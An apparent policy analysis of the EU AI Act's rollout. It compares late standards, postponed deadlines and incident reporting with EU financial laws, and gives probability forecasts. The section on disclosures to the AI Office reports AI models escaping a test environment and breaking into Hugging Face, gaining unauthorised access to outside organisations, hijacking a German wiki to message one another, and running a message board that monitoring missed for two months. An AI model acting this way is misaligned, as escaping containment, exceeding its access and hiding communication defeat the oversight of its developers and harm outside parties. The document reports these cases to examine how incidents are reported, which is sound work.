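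The study came from the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. Companies facing new duties have an interest in asking for more time, and there were too few interviews to give a reliable average. But the lower figure, six months for one standard, is modest, and firms will have to implement several standards at once.

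Providers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, but the Commission has yet to request a harmonised standard for these models. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission presents the code of practice as a comparable tool. But Parliament and Council decided in 2026 that the Commission no longer needs the power to approve codes by a binding act, because codes have such limited legal effect.

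### Whether voluntary standards matter less

A late harmonised standard may be somewhat less serious than a late technical standard in finance, because nobody has to follow it. When the SFDR standards arrived, managers had to adopt their format even if it didn't suit them, but an AI provider that has built a sound risk process from the text of Article 9 can keep it when the standard appears. Many systems already on sale will also be exempt from such requirements for a while.

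Financial firms face the same gap even though their detailed rules are binding, which weakens the argument. SFDR's duties applied for almost 22 months without the technical standards, and banks had to comply with DORA before the subcontracting rule was final. In both fields, the Level 1 law binds firms whether or not the detailed rules are ready. Without a standard, an AI provider has to show with its own evidence that its data are "sufficiently representative". A large company can pay lawyers and testers to do that, but a small one may depend on the standard.

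EU law on radio equipment offers a close precedent. Smith describes how manufacturers faced new cybersecurity duties before there was a harmonised standard for them. Nearly all had to plan for an expensive check by an outside body, though a standard would have let them assess their own products. The standard came only in 2025. Providers of biometric systems face the same problem under Article 43 of the AI Act, because they can assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Providers of other Annex III systems face uncertainty rather than an extra check.

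Smith also cites delays to standards for medical devices, machinery and cement, where revising one standard has taken more than a decade. He chose these cases to illustrate delay, so they are weak evidence of how common it is.

Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, arguing that keeping the original date without standards, guidance and national authorities risked a significant increase in costs. They would have had less reason to move a binding date if they had thought the voluntary standards were only a convenience. Late standards under the AI Act should therefore count nearly as much as late rules in finance, though somewhat less for systems already on sale and for firms able to prove compliance on their own.

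### Forecast: standards cited by June 2027

The central forecast is that the Official Journal will cite standards in about four of the ten requested areas by 2 June 2027, six months before the duties for Annex III systems apply. The summary of Kilian and colleagues' study gives six months as the shortest time for implementing one standard. The ten areas are risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Counting areas is safer than counting documents because the committee keeps splitting its drafts.

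- **Question.** Will at least five of the ten areas have a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal by 2 June 2027? The Commission's published decisions will settle it. A citation that covers only part of an area counts, and common specifications written by the Commission don't.
- **Base rate.** CEN and CENELEC have met 0 of the 2 deadlines that the Commission set, for which the rule of succession gives 25 percent. That is the starting figure for each of the nine areas still without a citation. It fits the question fairly well. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption, so at that speed a standard must be ready by about the end of February 2027, two months after the bodies' current target. SFDR and DORA both began to apply with some technical standards missing, but they are well known partly for that reason and can't supply a fair rate.
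- **Adjustments.** Risk management, logging and cybersecurity each gain 20 points, to 45 percent, because their enquiries began in May 2026. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation, and the same pace would bring these three to the Official Journal between 21 April and 12 May 2027. The margin is thin, and the German standards body was still collecting comments on the risk-management draft until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Transparency and human oversight gain 5 points, to 30 percent, because the committee first drafted them together with logging. Accuracy and robustness stay at 25. Datasets and conformity assessment lose 10 points, to 15 percent. The dataset draft was due to reach the Commission only in June 2026, before its enquiry could begin, and ETUC reported no progress on conformity assessment in its February survey of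 the drafts. The nine figures add up to 2.75, and quality management brings the total to 3.75.
- **Probability.** 30 percent for at least five areas. If the nine areas were independent, the figure would be 28 percent. They share one committee and one set of Commission reviewers, so they will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a total well above or below four more likely. The chance that all ten areas have a citation by then is about 1 percent.

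## Postponed deadlines

Missing standards also create pressure to postpone deadlines, as the AI Act's postponement in 2026 showed. If most standards are still unfinished in mid-2027, companies can ask for another delay for the same reason. Some EU financial laws took effect on schedule with gaps in their detailed rules, while others were postponed twice.

### What counts as a postponement

A postponement is a legal act that moves an application date already set in law. EU institutions can also relieve firms of a duty in other ways, but a count that included those would be a poor measure of changes to dates.

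Transitional relief keeps the deadline but temporarily relaxes the duty for some firms or products. For example, providers of generative AI systems already on sale before August 2026 got four extra months to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output.

Under supervisory forbearance, the law stays the same but supervisors hold back from enforcing it. The EBA can issue a "no-action letter", which advises national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing a rule for the time being. It issued one on new market-risk rules for banks, and when the Commission postponed those rules, EBA (2025) confirmed that the letter would remain in place.

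Repeal removes a duty, wholly or in part. The AI Act originally required firms to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Since July 2026, firms only have to take measures that support this knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level.

Postponement, non-enforcement and lighter requirements can substitute for one another. Even if a duty applies on schedule, supervisors may not enforce it or the Commission may lighten it, so keeping the date doesn't prove that the law took full effect.

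### The laws in the count

The sample includes every major EU financial act adopted since 2009 whose text set a date for its main duties to apply. A postponement counts if it delayed that date by at least six months for most of the firms concerned.

EMIR does not fit the rule because its text left the start dates for reporting and clearing to Level 2 measures. The 2024 banking package has two rows because the Commission could postpone its market-risk part separately. MiFID II, PRIIPs and MiCA fit the rule, but their timetables still need checking against the Official Journal, so all three count as unknown.

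| Law | Original date | Date now in law | Postponements | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | 1 November 2012 | 1 January 2016 | 2 | An amending law was unfinished; insurers and supervisors needed time to prepare |
| SFDR | March 2021 | unchanged | 0 | |
| DORA | 17 January 2025 | unchanged | 0 | |
| Banking package, main part | 1 January 2025 | unchanged | 0 | |
| Banking package, market-risk rules | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 2 | Other major jurisdictions were late |

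SFDR and DORA kept their dates despite their missing technical standards, so late detail is not enough to predict a postponement.

### Solvency II

Solvency II is a directive, so member states had to write it into national law by a transposition date, and insurers had to comply from a later application date. The 2009 text set these dates for 31 October and 1 November 2012, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/23/EU* (2012).

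A plan to amend Solvency II then delayed it. In January 2011 the Commission proposed another directive, Omnibus II, to adapt the law to the new system of European supervisors, in which EIOPA had just begun work. Without a delay, national parliaments would have had to transpose rules that were about to change. In a 2012 directive, the European Parliament and Council therefore moved the transposition deadline to 30 June 2013 and the application date to 1 January 2014. They explained that the later application date would give supervisors and insurers time to prepare.

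The June 2013 deadline for transposing Solvency II passed while negotiators were still arguing over Omnibus II. Member states were now legally late in transposing a directive that was expected to change. The Commission asked to extend the dates "one last time", arguing that Solvency II would otherwise have to start without the transitional rules and other adaptations planned in Omnibus II.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2013/58/EU* (2013), dated 11 December 2013, postponed Solvency II three weeks before insurers would have had to comply. It moved the transposition deadline to 31 March 2015 and the application date to 1 January 2016, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2013)680* shows. Solvency I stayed in force in the meantime.

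The start date for insurers was postponed twice, first by 14 months and then by 24, or 38 months in total.

### The market-risk rules for banks

Banks hold capital to absorb losses, including losses on the securities and derivatives they trade. After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, rewrote the method for calculating how much capital banks need for their trading. The new method, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), is part of the Basel III international standards, and the EU put it into law in the 2024 banking package.

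Banks compete across borders for trading business, so a bank in Paris is at a disadvantage if its rivals in New York need less capital for the same trade. Parliament and Council foresaw that other countries might be slow to adopt similar rules, so they let the Commission postpone the market-risk rules by up to two years. The Commission could do this by delegated act, a Level 2 measure that takes effect unless Parliament or Council objects.

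The Commission used its power to postpone the own funds requirements for market risk twice. In 2024 it moved the application date to 1 January 2026, and in June 2025 it added another year because other large jurisdictions had fallen further behind (European Commission, *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year*, 2025). The second postponement appeared in the Official Journal in September 2025 (A&O Shearman, *Delegated Regulation delaying application date of own funds requirements for market risk*, 2025).

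The Commission had by then used up its two years of postponement, so in June 2026 it kept the date of 1 January 2027 and adopted transitional relief instead. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes a multiplier that, for three years from that date, offsets the extra capital some banks would need under the new method. Parliament and Council were still examining the act in August 2026 (EBA, 2026). The Commission also intends to start work on permanent changes (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

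The market-risk rules can therefore start on the date now in law and still require much less of the affected banks than the 2024 text did. The Commission delayed them to protect EU banks from a competitive disadvantage, whereas lawmakers mainly cited missing standards and authorities when delaying the AI Act.

### Decisions that come at the last minute

EU lawmakers tend to settle these delays shortly before the old deadline. The Council approved the first Solvency II postponement 57 days ahead, and the second came 21 days ahead. The Official Journal published the second market-risk delay 104 days before banks would have had to comply, and the AI Act's postponement only nine days before its old deadline.

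A firm can't safely stop preparing when a delay has only been proposed. It pays for much of the compliance work and may then find that it had another year or two, while a competitor that bet on the delay saved the money. Repeated postponement rewards firms that wait, so more of them may be unprepared when the next deadline approaches.

A period without a proposed delay is also weak evidence that a deadline will hold. The Commission proposed the AI Act delay in November 2025, less than nine months before the August 2026 deadline.

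### Two base rates

Two of the five laws in the table with known timetables were postponed at least once. From this, the rule of succession gives an estimated 43 percent chance that the next such law will be postponed. The estimate would be 30 percent if none of the three laws with unknown timetables had been postponed, and 60 percent if all three had.

The EU has already postponed the AI Act's deadline once, so the relevant rate is how often a deadline that was postponed once is postponed again. This happened with both laws in the count, which gives an estimate of 75 percent under Laplace's rule of succession. The estimate is fragile because the histories of three other laws are unknown. If each of them had been postponed once and then kept its new date, the record would be 2 of 5 and the estimate 43 percent.

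Two cases are too few to estimate how often a delayed law is delayed again, but in both, the law was delayed again because the reason for the first delay remained. Omnibus II was still unfinished in 2013, and foreign regulators were still behind in 2025. Whether the AI Act is delayed again should therefore depend more on whether its standards and national authorities are ready in 2027 than on the number of earlier delays.

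### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. European Parliament and Council negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but they disagreed over the product laws in Annex I. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption to 29 May 2026, but according to the Official Journal, Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed on 8 July.

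The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for Annex I products by 12 months. Member states also got another year, until August 2027, to open a regulatory sandbox, where firms can test AI systems under an authority's supervision.

Most of the Act's other dates did not change. Clancy (2026) noted in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot would still start in August 2026.

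The Omnibus also narrowed the Act's definition of a "safety component", so that an AI feature that only assists users or improves a machine's performance isn't high-risk on that ground unless its failure would endanger people or property. It extended lower caps on fines to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm. The core requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and data quality, stayed largely the same.

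The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities and systems for outside assessment. It also tells the Commission to have supporting measures ready in due time, "to avoid further delays".

### Whether the delay bought anything useful

The clearest argument for the delay is that the system was not ready in August 2026. No harmonised standard had been cited in the Official Journal. Many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, according to Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Taidi explained that without those authorities, the EU cannot approve the outside bodies that assess certain systems.

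The TIC Council represents companies that do such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the system working. Its point also matters less for Annex III, where only biometric systems can need an outside assessor. But the missing authorities were a problem for all providers, who need an authority that can answer questions and supervise competitors.

Without the postponement, AI providers might have had to redo compliance work, much as hundreds of funds changed category under SFDR. A provider might, for example, have paid to redesign its data process in 2026 and again in 2028.

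The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that more time will not fix the Act's main faults, because they lie in its design. She says most of the Omnibus gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain", but she supports its new ban on systems that make sexual images without consent, because there the EU identified a specific problem and fixed it.

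Her most convincing example is the scope of the standards. The same documents must cover healthcare, policing and education, and wording that suits one field may be almost meaningless in another. A hospital that uses AI to rank patients by urgency and a university that uses it to mark exams need different evidence that their data are representative. If the standards committee uses general wording, providers will still have to work out the details themselves, however long they wait.

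Raposo also doubts that there will be enough assessment bodies qualified to check an AI system under both the AI Act and the law for the product that contains it. The Omnibus allows a single body to do both checks, but this helps only if qualified bodies exist. The delay could ease any shortage by giving new bodies time to apply and train staff, but it doesn't ensure that enough of them will.

She is less persuasive on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and she objects that few developers can confidently judge whether they have crossed that threshold. But developers far below it don't need a precise figure, and those near it are large companies that closely track their computing costs. The postponement also didn't affect these models.

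Raposo counts the unfinished standards among the design faults, although the drafters' problem is a lack of time. She wrote on 1 September 2026, and the Commission cited the first standard six weeks later. This only slightly weakens her claim that providers may be in the same position when the new date arrives, because one standard out of about 35 planned documents is slow progress.

Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, while civil-society groups criticise the Omnibus from the opposite position. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* presents a joint analysis by several European organisations, which criticise the EU for reopening important safeguards before they had begun to apply. The groups wanted guidance, resources, strong enforcement and timely work on standards instead. These measures would have helped in any case, but by November 2025 it was probably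 too late for them to produce a full set of standards by the following August.

The stronger objection is that job applicants, borrowers and others affected by high-risk systems must wait 16 more months for the Act's protections, and for some products the wait has no fixed end. A recruitment tool first sold to private employers in October 2027 will fall under the exemption for systems already on the market, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from its first day of sale. The delay therefore adds 16 months of new products to the exempt group, and a second postponement would add more.

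The Omnibus gave providers time they needed, but the delay disadvantages the people the Act protects. How much the extra time helps depends on what the Commission, the standards bodies and national governments do before December 2027. If they finish little, the delay will have brought little benefit, and the EU will again have to choose whether to postpone the deadlines.

### Forecast: a second move of the Annex III date

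- **Question.** Will the Official Journal publish, by 1 December 2027, an act that moves the date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems to a later one? The act must cover at least half of the areas listed in Annex III. Extra time only for systems already on sale doesn't count, nor does advice to authorities to hold back from enforcement.
- **Base rate.** Both financial laws that moved once also moved a second time, and 2 of 2 gives 75 percent. The forecast starts lower, at 50 percent, because laws that moved repeatedly are better known than laws that moved once and then kept their date. A start of 50 percent is what the rule of succession would give if two of the unknown laws had done the latter.
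- **Adjustments.** The need for a full new law takes off 10 points. The Commission could postpone the market-risk rules by delegated act, but it has no such power over the AI Act's dates. The Omnibus took 247 days from proposal to publication, and at that pace the Commission would have to propose another delay by about the end of March 2027. Parliament and Council can act faster: the second Solvency II postponement took less than six months, which would allow a proposal as late as June. Partial progress takes off another 5 points, because the Commission has cited one standard and three more drafts have entered public enquiry, whereas the causes of the two financial delays were wholly unresolved. The last 5 points come off because the Commission can write common specifications if standards are missing, and because the exemption for systems already on sale reduces the pressure from established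 providers. The apparent absence of a new proposal in early December 2026 changes nothing, since the Commission had not yet proposed the first delay at the same distance from its deadline.
- **Probability.** 30 percent. The figure would fall to about 10 percent if at least five of the ten requested areas have a cited standard by 2 June 2027, and rise to just under 40 percent if they don't.

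## What reporting costs and whether supervisors can use it

Supervisors learn much of what they know about a law's effects from reports that firms write about themselves. The AI Act relies on such reports too, and OpenAI has already filed one. EU financial law has relied on them for much longer.

A report is useful only if the firm files it on time, it passes automatic format checks, its content is accurate, and a supervisor uses it. The format checks reject reports with errors such as a missing field or an impossible date.

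Supervisors can't judge the quality of reported data only from the share of reports that databases reject. An EU law, SFTR, makes firms report transactions such as lending shares against collateral. Databases rejected only 2 percent of the reported transactions, according to ESMA (2022), but the two parties' reports agreed on the loan in only about 40 percent of cases and on the collateral in about 30 percent.

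### Why both sides report a derivative

Under EMIR, each party to a derivative must report it by the end of the next working day to a trade repository, one of the privately run databases that ESMA supervises. The report has more than 100 fields.

Having both parties report a contract costs more than having one report it, but it lets supervisors compare the two reports. According to the European Commission's 2019 fitness check of supervisory reporting, the United States required a report from only one party but was considering collecting some data from the other too.

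Suppose a bank in Frankfurt and a pension fund in Utrecht agree a ten-year interest-rate swap on €50 million on a Monday. Both report it on Tuesday under the same unique trade identifier. If the repositories find two reports with that identifier from those two parties, the trade counts as paired. They then compare the contents, such as the amount and the end date, and if these agree, the trade also counts as matched.

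If the fund mistypes the identifier, the two reports can't be paired, and supervisors see two half-reported contracts instead of one. If the fund types €5 million instead of €50 million, the reports pair but don't match. Both still pass the format checks, because €5 million is a valid amount. If both parties copy the same wrong end date from a broker, the reports match even though both are wrong. If neither party reports, the data contain no record of the trade.

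Firms often rely on a shared source for the data they report. Many depend on clearing houses and the banks that deal directly with them for identifiers, valuations and collateral figures, according to ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025), and those institutions often report inconsistently. Since 2020, a financial firm that trades with a small non-financial company has generally been responsible for both reports, so a match between them shows only that the firm's two reports are consistent.

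When two firms' reports disagree, comparing them also doesn't show which one is wrong, and the firms may have supervisors in different countries. This is less of a problem when a repository rejects a report, because the supervisor knows which firm's report it was.

### What the EMIR figures measure

The first three rows of the table come from ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021), the first in a series, and the last row comes from ESMA's 2022 announcement of the next edition.

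| What ESMA measured | Result | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed late | About 7 percent of daily submissions in early 2021 | Contracts that nobody reported |
| Open contracts where the other party reported nothing about its partner | 3.2 to 3.7 million in 2020, or 8 to 9 percent | Contracts that neither party reported |
| Sampled submissions that broke format or content rules | 40 percent in November 2019, 12 percent in January 2021 | Wrong values in a valid format |
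| Contracts without a daily update of their value | More than 20 percent in 2021 | Recent valuations that are wrong |

These figures don't form a single trend. The 2020 figure of 3.2 to 3.7 million includes only cases where one party reported nothing about the other. In 2022 ESMA also reported around 5 million contracts with no partner report, but that figure includes every failed pairing, even those caused by a mistyped identifier. Brexit also changed the population of reported contracts, since UK firms held about half of all open contracts in EU repositories until their EU reporting duty ended.

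The fall from 40 to 12 percent is better evidence of progress, because ESMA ran the same kind of check on a random sample each month. The valuations are more worrying, because between 4 and 11 million open contracts in the 2020 report had out-of-date ones, depending on the day. Firms had last valued hundreds of thousands of these contracts between 2015 and 2018, and some had probably ended without anyone closing the record. On one day, 748 contracts had a valuation date in the future.

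Even a very low error rate can badly distort a total. When ESMA prepared its first annual statistics on the EU derivatives market, it removed implausible entries. According to the fitness check, this left 99.99 percent of transactions untouched but cut the total value to 6 percent of what firms had reported. In summer 2020, ESMA found that a single firm's misreporting had inflated the number of open share-related contracts at one repository for weeks.

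### Where the errors come from

The fitness check is the broadest study of these problems. The Commission combined a public consultation, industry workshops, a cost study by the consultancy ICF and the think tank CEPS, and a map of the data fields that the main reporting laws required. Because public authorities made up about a tenth of the respondents to the consultation, the Commission questioned supervisors separately and received 44 responses from 35 national authorities.

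The Commission used the map to check firms' repeated claims that different laws made them report the same data twice. It found few exact duplicates but many requests for very similar data, often with different definitions or formats, which meant a firm couldn't simply reuse its first answer.

Both firms and supervisors blamed unclear rules for poor data. ESMA later found that member states differed on what counted as a derivative, so one party can report a contract that the other thinks is exempt. Complexity also makes the data worse, and EMIR covers many contracts written for a single deal. Small firms usually have simpler business, but their data can be worse than those of large firms because they have fewer staff and weaker systems.

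Data quality also suffered because reporting standards were often finalised so late that firms and supervisors had too little time to test the automatic checks that went with them. Quality improved as both sides gained experience, but often dropped again when the requirements changed. Supervisors and firms agreed that fewer changes and more preparation time would help. AI providers may face the same cycle when the Act's standards arrive.

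The data that supervisors used most often were also the best. The Commission suggested that this was because supervisors checked them more closely and enforced the rules for them more strictly. ESMA has some evidence for this. In 2019, national supervisors contacted a sample of firms that had left out the value of many contracts. A year later, about 65 percent of those firms had improved.

This doesn't prove that the contact worked. There was no comparison group, and supervisors chose the firms because their data were especially poor. Some of the worst performers in any year will do better the next year anyway. Still, the firms had several years to fix the problem before anyone raised it with them, so the contact probably accounts for much of the improvement.

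Follow-up can also stall between authorities. From August to December 2020, ESMA sent national supervisors 25 notices covering 2,309 suspicious values. It received feedback on 13 of the notices. Some firms corrected their figures, and others showed that the unusual values were right.

### Whether supervisors use the reports

Supervisors told the Commission that they regularly used the reports in all their work, including detecting misconduct, preparing inspections and testing how banks would cope with a crisis. A large majority also said that the post-crisis reporting rules had made them better at their jobs. They have an interest in saying so, since they helped design the reports and would lose data if the EU cut them. But their publications are independent evidence that the reports are useful. Before EMIR and its equivalent for alternative funds (such as hedge funds and private equity),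 nobody could publish a comprehensive EU-wide picture of either market.

The data on alternative funds also show that a report can reach a supervisor and still be of little use. When ESMA published its first annual statistics on these funds in 2019, only 24 national authorities had sent data to its central database, which covered 78 percent of known fund managers. ESMA couldn't use the figures on leverage, meaning how far funds increase their exposure by borrowing or using derivatives. Some firms had entered an amount of money where the form asked for a percentage.

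Reported data can be accurate and still not be what supervisors need. Several supervisors wanted to know each firm's total position in derivatives at the end of the day, because that shows how much it could lose. EMIR required firms to report individual transactions instead. This mismatch came from the Level 1 text, so ESMA couldn't fix it by writing better technical standards.

Firms complained that supervisors rarely explained what they did with the data. The Commission thought better feedback might improve the quality of the data, since firms take less care over a form if they doubt anyone reads it.

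The Commission concluded that reporting was broadly effective but less efficient than it could be. It had difficulty assessing how much reporting had contributed to financial stability or investor protection, because the reports work together with all the other post-crisis rules.

### What financial reporting costs

The ICF and CEPS study estimated that reporting to supervisors makes up about 30 percent of financial firms' compliance costs, ranging from 20 to 40 percent across sectors. It put the continuing cost to the whole EU industry at more than €4 billion a year. On average, an investment bank spent €45 million to set up its reporting and almost €17 million a year to run it. An asset manager spent less than €0.6 million on setup and €2.8 million a year after that.

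These sums are modest relative to the size of the firms, with continuing costs ranging from 0.5 to 1 percent of operating costs. The estimates are uncertain because firms find it hard to separate reporting costs from other compliance costs. The study attributed about 80 percent of reporting costs to EU rules, but the Commission thought this might be too high because national authorities would probably have collected much of the data anyway.

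Small firms spent about 3.5 percent of their annual operating costs on financial regulation as a whole, compared with about 3 percent for large firms, though the sample was too limited for definite conclusions. Most supervisors couldn't separate out their own reporting costs, and the few that could do so asked the Commission not to publish them.

Nobody could compare these costs with what the Commission had expected when it proposed the laws, because its impact assessments hadn't systematically covered reporting. The financial record therefore can't show whether official estimates of reporting costs tend to be too low or too high, so it can't be used to correct estimates of what the AI Act will cost.

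The 30 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the AI Act either, because the fitness check concentrated on regular, structured reporting. Repositories send ESMA tens of millions of EMIR records every day, and IT was financial firms' largest setup cost. Most AI Act reports are occasional documents. The nearest equivalent in finance is reporting triggered by a particular event, which the fitness check mostly left out.

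Filing should therefore cost AI providers much less than it costs banks. They will spend more on producing what they report, such as logs, test results and records of how a system behaves after sale. The Act requires much of this work anyway, so AI providers will probably also find it hard to say how much reporting costs them.

### The AI Act's own reports

EMIR's most useful feature is the second report, which lets a supervisor find errors and omissions that the first alone wouldn't show. Most AI Act reports have a single author, so any check has to come from someone else.

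| Report | Who receives it | Who might notice an error or omission |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents with the most advanced models | AI Office | Victims, researchers, staff |
| Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National authorities | Organisations using the system, people it affects |
| Entry in the EU database of high-risk systems | The public, for most uses | Public bodies that use the system |
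| Summary of a model's training content | The public | Copyright holders, in part |
| Model documentation | Authorities, and firms that build on the model | Firms that build on the model |

For high-risk systems, Article 73 generally gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less in the most serious cases. This deadline will matter in practice from December 2027. But a provider may not know that an incident has happened. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects older applicants for a year, the employer has the evidence, and the applicants may never find out why they were rejected.

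The database comes closer to EMIR's paired reports, though only for the public sector. Providers must register Annex III systems before selling them, and public authorities must register their use of them. A city council that tries to register a system for deciding on welfare benefits will therefore notice if the provider hasn't registered it. Private employers generally have no such duty, so an unregistered recruitment tool could escape notice. Most unregistered credit-scoring systems would be equally hard to spot.

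Model documentation works differently because a provider prepares it but gives it to an authority only when asked. This avoids collecting data that nobody reads. But the AI Office won't know whether a document is any good until it asks for it, and financial firms improved their data mainly where supervisors checked it. The Office could get some of the same effect by requesting a few documents each year, even when nothing has gone wrong.

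Training summaries are public, but readers can't test whether a summary is complete because they have no access to the training data. A newspaper might find out that a model was trained on its archive and see that the summary omits it, but few other readers could make even that limited check.

The European Commission has opened channels that could supply some of the missing second reports. Anyone can send the AI Office a complaint about the AI systems it supervises, and staff of AI providers can report violations securely. Firms that build on another company's model have their own channel. All these channels depend on people coming forward, so they will reveal some omissions, but the Commission can't use them to measure how many there are.

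### OpenAI's disclosures to the AI Office

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about the incident (Bastians and Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). It published a 38-page account on 26 August after working with the security company CrowdStrike and the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

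This was much more than problem firms usually provide under EMIR. Even so, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

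The requests are encouraging because they show the AI Office read the disclosures closely enough to find gaps. But the Office has not published what was missing, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies left out something important or officials just wanted more detail.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*) to the AI Office without undue delay. Bastians and Herbosch think the break-in was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

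Küsters reaches the opposite conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. He points out that the model was unreleased, that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and that the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on sale.

Much depends on whether the reporting duty applies to the company or to each model. OpenAI has other advanced models on the market, so it is a provider with reporting duties whatever the status of the model that escaped. But if the duty covers only incidents involving released models, the Act leaves out the period when companies test the most dangerous abilities. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators also cover test flights. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from testing, which seems right however the courts would interpret the duty.

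Another incident shows how much the system depends on what companies notice and choose to report. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said the company had sent an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

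The Commission would not say when it received the report. If OpenAI filed before the researchers published, the AI Office learned of the incident from the company, as the Act intends. Otherwise, the Office could already have read the main facts in the press.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. The wiki incident caused no measurable harm, so it isn't clear that either deadline applied. It was also unclear whether OpenAI had to report another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act doesn't clearly define how serious an incident must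 be before a provider has to report it.

EMIR has a similar weakness, since a party won't report a contract that it doesn't think counts as a derivative. But the other party's report can reveal the disagreement. With the wiki, the second report came from researchers who happened to look. Hugging Face, a large company, could confirm the break-in itself, but the victim of a smaller incident might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

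A company can also fail to notice what its own models are doing. OpenAI's agents had set up a message board inside its systems before the Hugging Face break-in. The monitoring system missed the board for about two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it, according to Küsters' account of a talk by two OpenAI employees. The Act's reporting duty can't help with incidents nobody has found, so the AI Office has good reason to ask about monitoring as well as incidents.

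The AI Office can probably read every report it gets from model providers, because there are few providers. The Next Web put the enforcing unit's staff at 36 in August 2026. National authorities will find it harder to read every report on high-risk systems, which are far more numerous. Those reports will be less standardised than EMIR's, so software will catch fewer of their errors.

### Forecasts: the first figures on AI Act reports

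The first forecast is about whether the public will soon learn how many incident reports the AI Office receives.

- **Question.** Will the Commission publish, by 31 December 2027, the total number of serious-incident reports that the AI Office has received from providers of general-purpose models over a stated period? Any official document counts, including an answer to a question in Parliament. A spokesperson's confirmation of a single report doesn't.
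- **Base rate.** The closing date is 17 months after enforcement began. ESMA published its first EU-wide figures that quickly in 1 of 3 financial cases, which gives 40 percent. For SFTR it took nine months. For EMIR, where reporting began in 2014, the first annual statistics came in 2018, and for alternative funds they came in 2019.
- **Adjustments.** A simple total needs no data cleaning, which adds 10 points. Few companies make such models, so even a total could point to one of them, and the Commission has already declined to say when OpenAI filed its report on the wiki. This takes off 10 points. Another 5 come off because ESMA could reuse its EMIR methods for SFTR, while the AI Office has no earlier system to build on.
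- **Probability.** 35 percent.

The second forecast concerns the quality of the reports, and it covers all five types in the table of AI Act reports.

- **Question.** When the Commission or a national authority first publishes a figure for the quality of any of these reports, will at least 10 percent of them be late, missing, incomplete or wrong on some measure? The question closes on 31 December 2029 and is void if no authority has published such a figure.
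- **Base rate.** The first detailed figures crossed that line in 3 of 3 financial cases, which gives 80 percent. In ESMA's first EMIR report, 12 percent of sampled submissions still contained errors. Under SFTR, firms reported 10 percent of transactions late, and more than half of the loan data didn't match. For alternative funds, 22 percent of known managers were missing from the database.
- **Adjustments.** ESMA could run automatic checks on millions of records and publish several measures at once. AI authorities will often judge documents by hand and may publish only one measure, which takes off 10 points. Uncertainty about what providers must report, and by when, adds 5.
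- **Probability.** 75 percent, if an authority publishes a figure at all.

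## Products and firms that leave the market

A firm that finds an EU law too expensive or too uncertain can stop selling in the EU instead of complying. Critics of a law often point to such departures, and companies often threaten them. But "leaving the market" can mean at least five things, and showing that the law caused each one takes different evidence.

- A firm leaves when it stops serving EU customers altogether. The law is a likely cause if the firm carries on elsewhere and similar firms outside the EU don't close at the same rate. A firm that shuts down worldwide has probably failed for other reasons.
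- A firm withdraws a product when EU customers could buy it before and now can't. Sales should stop close to the application date and continue for customers whom the law doesn't cover.
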